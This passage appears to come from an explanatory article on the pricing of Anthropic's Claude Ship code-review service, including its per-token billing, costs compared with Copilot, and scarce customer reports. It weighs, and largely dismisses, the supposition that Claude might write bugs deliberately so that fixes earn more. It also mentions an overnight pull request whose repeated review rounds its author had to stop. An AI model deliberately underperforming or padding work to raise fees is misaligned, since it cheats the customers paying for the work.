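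The answer to the second question is that writers of all kinds make mistakes they can catch on a second reading. Companies also pay human developers for the time they spend both introducing bugs and fixing them. But Anthropic charges by the token, so it earns more when a fix takes three attempts, while a salaried developer earns the same.

Claude Ship strengthens the objection, because Anthropic now charges for fixing code as well. Suppose a review costs $10, as assumed earlier, and a fix by PR Steward costs $5. If the shop runs Code Review after every push, a clean change costs $10. A change with one bug costs $25 for two reviews and the fix, on top of what Anthropic charged for the tokens Claude used to write the bug.

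Writing bad code on purpose would still be a poor strategy for Anthropic. A hundred such bugs a month would bring in an extra $1,500. But if the shop's ten developers got tired of them and switched to a competitor, Anthropic would lose the review fees and, by its own averages, $1,500 to $2,500 a month in Claude Code fees. The more realistic worry is that Anthropic has less reason than its customers to prevent unnecessary rounds, like those on the overnight pull request described earlier. According to 新智元, its author finally had to stop it.

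Sawers doesn't quote a reply from Anthropic's staff. In its March announcement, Anthropic defended the price by describing Code Review as "a more thorough (and more expensive) option" than its open-source GitHub Action, which remained available. The company explained what customers get for the money but didn't address the incentive.

The price also drew complaints. Sawers reports that GitHub charged about $0.04 for a Copilot review once a subscriber had used up the monthly allowance. By Anthropic's estimate at the time, $20 would have bought one review from Claude or about 500 from Copilot. The comparison doesn't account for how many bugs each would find, and the prices may have changed since, but it explains why some developers were annoyed.

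Customers who share the worry about incentives can check the analytics page. If a repository's review costs rise faster than its number of pull requests, they may be paying for repeated rounds of review.

### Reports from customers

There are very few reports from customers who have used Claude Ship since November 23. Anthropic chose the comments from Carvana and TELUS, which appeared with the launch and so describe earlier use. The Hacker News commenters who praised the service spoke as people who had built something similar or planned to suggest it at work, not as users.

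A YouTube video's claim that Claude Ship had reviewed 100,000 pull requests in its first week is almost certainly wrong. GYIBB found the video on a channel with 21 subscribers, and GYIBB's page is dated November 24, when the service was one day old.

It is too early to hold the shortage of reports against Claude Ship. Anthropic tells most customers to begin in observe mode, and a team that started a four-week trial on launch day won't finish it until December 21. Some Enterprise customers will still be using their launch credits in February, so more results may appear then.
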